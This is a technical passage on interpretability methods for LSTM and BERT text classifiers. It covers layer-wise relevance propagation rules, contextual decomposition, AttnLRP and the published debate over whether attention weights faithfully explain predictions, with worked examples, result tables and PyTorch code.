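Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a label's score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the words. LRP scores represent shares of the label's score, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small change. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, whose layers mostly compute weighted sums. LSTMs and BERT also multiply computed values by each other, and BERT divides by a standard deviation, so both models need extra rules.

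### Conservation and the epsilon rule

The relevance $R_j$ of a unit is its share of the score. Conservation requires the shares in every layer to add up to the score. For a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of unit $j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

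The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As an example, take two inputs, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, and two units, $z_1 = 2a_1 + a_2 = 4$ and $z_2 = 3a_1 - a_2 = 1$. The label's score is $F = z_1 + 2z_2 = 6$, so $z_1$ has relevance 4 and $z_2$ has relevance 2. With $\epsilon = 0$, the inputs receive:

| Input | From $z_1$ | From $z_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 3/1 × 2 = 6 | 8 |
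| $a_2$ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | −2/1 × 2 = −4 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Setting $a_1$ to zero lowers the score by 8, and setting $a_2$ to zero raises it by 2. LRP therefore gives the same answer as occlusion here. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that this holds for any purely linear network. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many words the text has.

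Relevance is usually conserved only approximately. With $\epsilon = 1$ at $z_2$, its inputs would receive 3 and −2, so half of its relevance would disappear. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.001, which loses very little. Biases also absorb relevance. If 1 of the 4 in $z_1$ came from a bias, a quarter of that unit's relevance would stay with the bias, which has no inputs to pass it on to. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) leave this share with the bias by default, but their paper, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, also describes a version that spreads it equally over the inputs.

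LRP passes relevance unchanged through a function of a single number, such as $\tanh$ or GELU. This matters when the function has levelled off. If $F = \tanh(z)$ and $z = 3$, LRP gives $z$ a relevance of 0.995, while gradient times input gives it 0.03. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, explain that the two methods agree when $\epsilon$ approaches zero and the only nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. LSTMs and BERT both use other nonlinear functions.

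### The rules for an LSTM

An LSTM step contains weighted sums, products with gates, and the addition that updates the memory. Arras and colleagues added one rule for the products: the signal gets all the relevance and the gate gets none. The signals are the cell input $z_t$, the previous memory $c_{t-1}$, and $\tanh(c_t)$. Going backwards through one step, with all products and divisions entry by entry, the rules are:

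| Forward computation | Backward rule |
|---|---|
| $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | All of $R(h_t)$ goes to $c_t$ |
| $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ | $z_t$ gets the share $i_t z_t / c_t$ of $R(c_t)$, and $c_{t-1}$ gets $f_t c_{t-1} / c_t$ |
| $z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$ | The epsilon rule divides $R(z_t)$ among $x_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and the bias |

No relevance flows into the gates, so none reaches a word through the gates' weight matrices. Poerner and colleagues describe the same rule as treating each gate as a weight that differs from one time step to the next.

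In the first section's worked example, the memory after "not" was −0.35, the sum of 0.45 carried over from earlier words and −0.80 added at "not". Suppose this memory has a relevance of 0.70 for the label "negative". The cell input at "not" then gets −0.80/−0.35 × 0.70 = 1.60, and the earlier memory gets 0.45/−0.35 × 0.70 = −0.90. The 1.60 does not all go to the word "not", because the previous hidden state also contributed to the cell input.

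Relevance fades as it passes back through the forget gates over many steps. In the chapter that supplied the LSTM equations, Arras and colleagues show that in a simplified LSTM whose cell input depends only on the current word, a step's relevance is proportional to $i_t z_t$ times the product of all later forget gates. This product of forget gates also appears in the gradient's direct path. It reflects how much of the stored value remains in the final memory, so the fading is not necessarily an error.

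The chapter also proposes LSTMs that are easier to explain. One version fixes the forget gate at 1, makes every cell input positive, and lets the words affect the memory only through the cell input. Contributions then cannot cancel or fade inside the memory. These designs help someone about to train a model, but an existing classifier would have to be replaced by one that may make different predictions.

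### Why the signal gets everything

The 2017 argument for the rule, which gives the gate no relevance, is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If an input gate is 0.1, the product $i_t z_t$ is small, so it contributes little to the memory and receives little relevance. The gate's value therefore affects how much relevance the signal gets.

The 2019 chapter supports this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point. If $a_g$ and $a_s$ are the gate's and the signal's values before their nonlinear functions, and $C$ is a constant, the product's relevance is approximately

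$$\hat R(a_g, a_s) = \sigma(a_g)\,\tanh(a_s)\,C.$$

The reference is the nearest point where this relevance is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero there while the gate keeps its value. Because the gate has not changed, its term in the expansion is zero, and only the signal's term remains. This term does not match the relevance exactly, since at $a_s = 3$ it has a factor of 3 where $\tanh$ gives 0.995. The match would be exact if the LSTM used ReLU or no function in place of $\tanh$.

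The result depends on the choice of reference. Using no signal and the same gate as the reference is mathematically convenient. But someone who asks why "good" had so little effect after "not" is comparing the same signal under a different gate, and in that comparison the gate accounts for the whole difference.

Other researchers have divided the relevance equally between gate and signal, or in proportion to their values. The proportional rule is unstable when the two have opposite signs. A gate of 0.8 and a signal of −1 add up to −0.2, so the gate gets −4 times the relevance of the product and the signal gets 5 times. Arras and colleagues had to raise $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep this rule stable.

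### Subtraction with one memory cell

It is hard to know which words in a real sentence an LSTM should have used, so Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs with a single memory cell on arithmetic. Each input is a sequence of random numbers, and the model has to add two of them or subtract the second from the first. Each time step has a two-entry vector, with the number in the first entry if it is one of the two to be used and in the second entry otherwise.

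They trained 50 models per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. All the models had a mean squared error below 0.0001. Since the correct answer to the subtraction task is $n_a - n_b$, relevance at the first number should rise with $n_a$, relevance at the second should fall as $n_b$ rises, and all other steps should get none. The table gives the subtraction results.

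| Method | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |

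Two steps out of 13 or 14 would get about 15% of the relevance by chance, so the proportional rule did no better than guessing. Occlusion probably failed because the models were never trained on sequences with only one number to subtract. On addition, the first four methods all had correlations above 99.9%. A model can add two numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract them it has to track the order, which requires its gates.

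A test on sentences shows a difference between LRP and gradient times input that the task does not. Arras and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM that classified film reviews into five grades of sentiment with 46.3% accuracy, by deleting up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. They scaled the change in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion by occlusion scores 100.

| Method | Most relevant words deleted from correctly classified sentences | Least relevant words deleted from misclassified sentences |
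|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient (squared norm) | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

In the second column, the lowest-scoring words should count against the correct label, so deleting them should help the model. The squared gradient has no sign, so it cannot identify such words. Occlusion has an advantage in both columns because it calculates its scores by deleting words. LRP came close to occlusion in the first column without deleting anything. The gap between 97 and 92 is too small to matter, given standard deviations of up to 16.

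Contextual decomposition did well in deletion tests on sentences but failed on subtraction, so a good result in a deletion test does not guarantee that a method handles gates correctly.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition goes forwards through the LSTM. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced it as a way to score a phrase. The user chooses a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into two parts,

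$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ includes everything that involves other words. It splits the cell state in the same way. If $w_k$ contains the label's weights, the phrase's score is $w_k^\top\beta_T$ at the last step $T$. An LSTM's interactions are often the interesting part, and this method can score "not good" as a unit. LRP gives one score per word, and adding the scores for "not" and "good" does not reveal how much of the total came from combining them.

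Contextual decomposition separates a phrase's contribution, $\beta$, from everything else, $\gamma$. Weighted sums split easily, since $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. Gates are harder to split because the phrase, the other words and the bias all go into one sigmoid. The method gives each of the three a share of the sigmoid's output by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. It then multiplies out the products in the cell update. The input gate and the cell input have three parts each, so their product has nine terms. The forget gate has three parts and the previous memory has two, so their product has six. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), a study of grammar in an LSTM language model, counts the same 15 terms and notes that someone has to choose which of them belong to the phrase.

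In the original method, a term counts towards a phrase's score only if it involves no words outside the phrase. The product of the signal from "good" and the part of the gate that "not" controls therefore goes into $\gamma$ when the phrase is either word alone, and is included in the score when the phrase is "not good".

Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates caused the failure on subtraction. For example, if two words each contribute 2 to the input of a $\tanh$, the output is $\tanh(4) = 0.999$, and each word gets a share of 0.50. But either word alone would have produced 0.964, so removing one would lower the output by only 0.035. The shares add up to the output but poorly describe each word's effect. Contextual decomposition is also slower than LRP because it needs a separate pass for each word or phrase.

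Xisen Jin and colleagues extended contextual decomposition to BERT in 2020. BERT's residual connections and linear maps can be split into a part from the phrase and a part from the other words as easily as an LSTM's weighted sums. Attention weights and layer normalisation raise the same problem as an LSTM's gates, because the phrase and the other words jointly determine a number that multiplies both parts.

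### Attention and normalisation in BERT

Ali and colleagues solved this problem for LRP by treating the attention weights as constants. The head's output at position $i$ is then an ordinary weighted sum of value vectors, $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, and the epsilon rule applies, again entry by entry:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,v_j}{y_i}\,R(y_i).$$

When the attention weights are treated as constants, the queries and keys get no relevance. Treating the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant too leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear.

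In the previous section's example, the last entry of the vector $(1, 2, 6)$ is 1.39 after normalisation. If we explain that value with ordinary gradient times input, the scores for the three entries add up to zero. If we hold the divisor constant, the scores are −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to 1.39. The first two are negative because, with a constant divisor, raising either entry only raises the mean, which lowers the result.

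Neither rule needs special software. PyTorch's `detach()` leaves a value unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it. An experimenter can detach the attention weights and the divisor, run the model, and compute gradient times input as usual. The same technique works for the unrolled LSTM from the section on extracting states:

```python
def keep(act, a):                      # passes relevance through unchanged
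    return a * (act(a) / a).detach()   # a must not contain exact zeros

# LSTM: replaces the last lines of the loop over words
i, f, o = i.sigmoid().detach(), f.sigmoid().detach(), o.sigmoid().detach()
g = keep(torch.tanh, g)
c = f * c + i * g
h = o * keep(torch.tanh, c)

# BERT: attention and layer normalisation
A = scores.softmax(-1).detach()
head = A @ V
mean = x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
std = (x.var(-1, unbiased=False, keepdim=True) + 1e-12).sqrt()
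y = (x - mean) / std.detach() * weight + bias
```

The predictions stay the same up to rounding, so comparing them is a useful check on the code. With SDPA, where the attention weights are not available, one can detach the queries and keys instead, because the text affects the weights only through them. BERT's feed-forward blocks need `keep` for GELU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of LRP for Transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, left this step out.

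Ali and colleagues tested each rule separately on Transformers for sentiment. In the restoring test from the previous section, a higher score is better. A second test removes the least relevant words first and measures the squared change in the model's output, so a smaller change is better.

| Treated as constant | SST-2, restoring | SST-2, removing | Film reviews (IMDB), restoring | Film reviews (IMDB), removing |
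|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation divisor | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. On IMDB, the attention rule alone made the restoring score slightly worse. The rules also made the relevance scores add up to nearly the model's output, and biases probably cause the small deviations. These results strongly support treating the divisor as constant, but give much weaker support for doing the same with attention weights.

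Ali and colleagues also applied the method to a published sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to look for bias in how it handles names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But the names that pushed predictions furthest towards positive included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while those that pushed them furthest towards negative included "chan" and "castro". A tester could confirm this bias by swapping the names and rerunning the classifier.

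### What constant gates and attention weights leave out

An attention weight in BERT, like a gate in an LSTM, is a number that the model computes from the text and multiplies by a signal. Treating either as a constant gives the signal all the relevance, and Arras, Puri and colleagues state that the two rules are equivalent. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), rules of this kind explain the network conditioned on the attention pattern it produced. They do not explain why the model produced that pattern.

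A hypothetical classifier shows what this omits. It computes its score for "positive" by multiplying a signal by a gate. The word "good" provides a signal of 2, and the word before it sets the gate to 0.1 for "not", 0.9 for "very" and 0.8 if neither precedes it.

| Text | Score | Relevance of first word | Relevance of "good" | Occlusion score of first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
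| very good | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The relevance scores in both rows add up to the prediction, so conservation holds. But "not" gets no relevance for lowering the score from 1.6 to 0.2, so a method can satisfy conservation and still assign relevance to the wrong words.

Trained LSTMs do better than this example suggests. Arras, Osman and colleagues averaged LRP scores over 213 two-word phrases in which a word like "not" preceded a positive word and the model predicted "negative". The negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, as a reader would expect. In the 2017 study, the sign of a negation's relevance depended on what followed it. For the label "very negative", "n't" had positive relevance before "worth" and negative relevance before "waste".

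LRP can detect these effects because "not" also influences signals. The word adds to the memory itself, and its hidden state enters the next cell input through $U_z$. The heat map leaves out whatever "not" did through the gates and doesn't show how large that effect was.

The subtraction task cannot settle the matter either. Its correct explanation gives relevance only to the values of the two numbers, although the LSTM also has to work out which numbers count and which came first. The test therefore favours a rule that gives the gates no relevance. Arras and colleagues deliberately removed separate markers from the task because nobody could say how much relevance a marker should get.

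A more direct test would be to save all the gate values for "The film was not good", replace "not" with "very", and run the LSTM again with the saved gates. The score could then change only through the signals. Comparing this change with the change in a normal run would show how much of the effect depends on the gates. In BERT, the experiment would fix the attention weights, and a second version could also fix the normalisation divisors. If the score changes by nearly the same amount in the fixed and normal runs for a given classifier, treating the multipliers as constants loses little.

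### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted attention weights to receive relevance too. Their method divides the relevance of each product $A_{ij}v_j$ equally between the weight and the value. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax. If $s_j$ is the raw score before softmax and $A_j$ the resulting weight, the rule is

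$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(A_j) - A_j\sum_m R(A_m)\Big).$$

Finally, it divides the relevance of each raw score equally between the query and the key.

Suppose one head at the position of "good" has a raw score of 2 for "not" and 0 for "good" itself. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are −3 and 1, the output is −2.52, and its relevance for "negative" is 2.52 if the label's weight is −1. The two methods distribute it as follows:

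| Recipient | Constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "not" | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Key of "not" | 0 | 0.21 |
| Value of "good" | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Query of "good" | 0 | 0.21 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 0.84 |
| Total | 2.52 | 2.52 |

When the attention weights are held constant, "good" counts slightly against the negative label, but AttnLRP gives it a positive total because its query helped to select "not". AttnLRP's description may be more complete, but a third of the relevance is no longer assigned to any word. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

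Under this rule, adding 1 to both raw scores would change their relevance, even though the attention weights and everything else in the model would stay the same. The relevance of the raw score for "not" would rise from 0.42 to 0.63, and that for "good" would fall from 0 to −0.21.

Equal splits have a similar problem, which You and colleagues identified. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If a model first multiplies 2 by 3, the three factors get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any factor to zero removes the entire 24. The researchers then built two versions of a small attention network without softmax that computed identical outputs in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. The softmax in BERT prevents this kind of reordering, so the experiment does not show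 how large the problem is in practice.

### Relevance for positions

BERT adds a position vector to each word-piece vector, and LRP can assign relevance to both. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, apply the epsilon rule to this sum. If $E_i$ is the word-piece vector, $P_i$ the position vector and $x_i$ their sum, then

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(x_i).$$

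BERT sums word-piece, position and segment vectors to form its input, so each needs a share of the relevance. A method that reports only the word-piece share loses the rest, and its scores no longer add up to the prediction. Attributing relevance to the summed vector avoids this loss but does not separate the three contributions.

For text, Bakish and colleagues tested only models from the Llama family, which rotate queries and keys according to position instead of adding position vectors. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews, they restored words in order of relevance, as Ali and colleagues had done. AttnLRP scored 0.779, relevance for positions alone scored 0.771, and the two combined scored 0.796.

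Positions alone do almost as well as words, but a high position score doesn't mean that the word's place in the sentence mattered. In these models, the relevance of a position is the average of the relevance of its query and its key, which both also depend on the word. With constant attention, rotated positions would get no relevance because they act only through queries and keys, while BERT's position vectors would still get some because they also reach the values.

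The final scores also leave out negative contributions, so they cannot show that a word counts against a label, and they may no longer add up to the prediction. For BERT, the rule for position vectors is sound, but these experiments do not show how much it helps.

### Which rule works better on BERT?

You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on two sentiment datasets and compared both kinds of LRP with occlusion, in which they masked one token at a time. They also deleted words in order of relevance. The deletion score is the difference between deleting the least relevant words first and deleting the most relevant words first, and higher is better.

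| Method | SST: correlation with occlusion | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with occlusion | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short SST texts, treating attention weights as constant agreed with occlusion much better than AttnLRP did. This is unexpected, because masking a word changes the attention weights, and only AttnLRP assigns relevance to them. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule. When they switched the rule off in one layer at a time, agreement improved most in the middle and later layers.

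However, agreement with occlusion is a questionable standard here. On IMDB, occlusion's own deletion score was less than half that of either LRP method, perhaps because long reviews are repetitive, so masking one word changes little. By deletion score, AttnLRP is slightly better on SST and constant attention on IMDB, so neither is clearly better in this study.

The comparison by Arras, Puri and colleagues uses grammar instead of sentiment. The model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. Using about 29,000 examples per model, they measured how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

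| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

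ALTI-Logit, like contextual decomposition, splits the model's vectors during the forward pass. It treats attention weights as constants and does not trace the output of feed-forward blocks back to the words. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT because BERT normalises after each addition, while the method assumes normalisation comes first.

AttnLRP did better than constant attention on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and the researchers could not explain why. On BERT-base, the plain gradient norm found the subject as often as AttnLRP. The task may also suit AttnLRP, because a model has to match the verb to its noun and probably uses attention for much of that. The ranking may not carry over to a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, since these were language models choosing a word.

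Arras and colleagues also made AttnLRP easier to run. They replace each product $ab$ with half of $ab$ plus a detached copy of the other half. The product keeps its value, but each factor gets half the gradient, as the equal split of relevance requires. The softmax needs no change because its rule is the same as gradient times input. On BERT-base, this implementation was nearly twice as fast as the original software.

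Researchers have not settled on one rule. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image Transformers, returned to treating attention weights as constants to conserve relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to each operation in the recorded computation graph, so users would no longer have to write rules for each kind of layer. This would make it easier to run LRP on both an LSTM and BERT, but someone would still have to decide how to divide a product's relevance between its factors.

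## Attention weights in an LSTM classifier and in BERT

Relevance propagation treats attention weights as one quantity among many. A simpler and very common practice is to display the weights themselves as the explanation, shading words with higher weights darker. Whether this makes sense depends on the model, because "attention weight" means different things in an LSTM classifier and in BERT.

### Five weights or 7,056

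An LSTM classifier with attention pooling has one attention layer, which sits between the hidden states and the output. It gives each hidden state a raw score, turns the scores into weights, and averages the states:

$$\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}(a),\qquad a_t = v^\top\tanh(W_a h_t + b_a),\qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

"The film was not good" gets five weights. Since the output layer is linear before its softmax, the score of label $k$ is

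$$w_k^\top s + b_k = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w_k^\top h_t) + b_k,$$

a weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would get, plus a constant. The weight has no sign, so a word with a high weight may count for the label, against it, or hardly at all.

BERT-base's 144 attention heads produce 7,056 weights for the same sentence. These heads help compute the hidden vectors, whereas the LSTM classifier's attention layer averages hidden states that the LSTM has already computed. Many operations follow each head, so no formula as simple as the one above connects a weight in BERT to the label.

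### Do an LSTM's weights agree with other importance scores?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long dispute about attention weights in LSTM classifiers. Jain and Wallace argued that if these weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

They trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention and, for comparison, networks that process each word's vector separately before the attention layer. They ranked the words in every test text by attention weight, gradient and occlusion. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table gives average values for one label in each dataset.

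| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and occlusion | Separate words: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| World or business news | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

A value of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. The weight at "good" applies to a hidden state that may depend on every word, but a heat map shows it on "good" alone.

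Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that barely matter. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few words with large scores. For ordinary LSTMs, it reported correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the hockey and baseball texts. The models differed from Jain and Wallace's, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that unimportant words could add noise to τ, but replied that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and occlusion, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Attention in an LSTM therefore seems to pick out many of the most important words but rank the rest poorly.

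### Can other weights give the same prediction?

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. In one negative film review, the weights highlighted "waste", and shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found adversarial weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. They found adversarial weights for many texts in most datasets. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic, apparently because a few words indicate the diagnosis.

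Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to these experiments. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, and no trained model had produced the adversarial weights. Searching separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without it being the only one.

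They then ran four tests. The first trained LSTMs with equal weights for all words. This barely reduced accuracy on the two news datasets, so they excluded both, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second trained eight models from different random starts. The weights stayed similar across models on SST. On the diabetes dataset, they varied considerably for texts with the negative label, which makes the adversarial weights for those texts less surprising.

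The third test used the LSTM's attention weights in a network that processes each word separately. The fourth test used a complete adversarial LSTM, trained to imitate the original LSTM's predictions with different attention weights. The table gives F1 scores, including those for the word-by-word network when it uses the adversary's attention weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
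|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

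The simpler network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. But they can help with the task without faithfully explaining the LSTM's predictions. The LSTM had also read the whole text before computing them, so they may pass on information about the label as well as about which words are important.

Adversarial LSTMs could be trained, although their attention weights differed less from the originals than those found in the per-text search. The IMDB model that supplied the weights in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original. Yet the word-by-word network performed worse with that model's weights than with equal weights. An LSTM can therefore classify well even when its attention weights indicate little about which words matter.

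The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. They also write that their adversarial models should make people cautious about expecting attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output layer, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent models with a final attention layer over sentences, removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in over 84% of texts in each of four datasets, neither removal changed the label.

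They then removed attention weights in ranked order until the label changed. In 10 of 16 models, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight took fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves for more than half the test texts. Attention weights are therefore a noisy measure of how much even the states they multiply affect the label.

### Similar hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues proposed a reason why changing the weights often has so little effect. If the hidden states are nearly the same at every word, any weighted average of them is nearly the same too. They measured this similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean state $\bar h$:

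$$\operatorname{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos(h_t,\bar h).$$

On the eight text classification datasets, the LSTMs had conicity values between 0.46 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.25 for random vectors of the same size.

Suppose the five hidden states of the example sentence have scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1 for "negative" against "positive". Their weighted average lies between 1.8 and 2.2 whatever the weights are, so the probability of "negative" stays between 0.86 and 0.90. If the scores were 0, 0.5, 0, 4 and −2, the weights could move the probability anywhere between 0.12 and 0.98.

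We cannot tell from conicity alone which case applies. A value of 0.69, as on IMDB, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the mean, so the states can still differ in the direction that matters for the label. Mohankumar and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by adding conicity to the training loss as a penalty and comparing the resulting "Diversity LSTM" with the ordinary one.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
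|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Conicity | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Yelp reviews | Conicity | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Yelp reviews | Accuracy | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Yelp reviews | Attention on punctuation | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Yelp reviews | Correlation with gradients | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Punctuation makes up 11% of the Yelp tokens, so the ordinary LSTM gave it well over its share of attention. Shuffling the attention weights changed the Diversity LSTM's output much more than the ordinary LSTM's, and its label flipped after fewer removals in order of attention. These results support the proposed mechanism. Human judges preferred the Diversity LSTM's heat maps for 72% of the Yelp texts, though this is only evidence that the maps look plausible to people.

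The penalty does not help explain an existing classifier, because it produces a new model that may use different words. It also did not help on every dataset, and on SNLI the correlation between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

### Why BERT gives so much attention to the separator

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through pre-trained BERT-base. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, [SEP], which occurs twice in each input. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token input, the two separators would together get about 1.6%.

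More than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to the separators themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other tokens to use. If it did, heads should spread their attention widely when they compute the vector at [SEP].

Clark and colleagues suggest that heads use [SEP] as a "no-op", a way to do nothing. Softmax forces each row of weights to sum to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, but for words that are not nouns it mostly attends to [SEP]. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients with respect to the [SEP] weights were very small, so changing those weights slightly would barely affect BERT's predictions.

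The vectors that the weights multiply help to explain how this works. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O,$$

and measure token $j$'s contribution by the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.80 and "not" a weight of 0.15. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 6, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.90, so "not" contributes more than twice as much.

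In BERT-base, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for [SEP], so high weights tended to go with short vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also had shorter vectors for frequent words but did not give them noticeably lower weights. Vector length is an incomplete measure because it shows how much a token adds to the output but not whether the addition favours the label.

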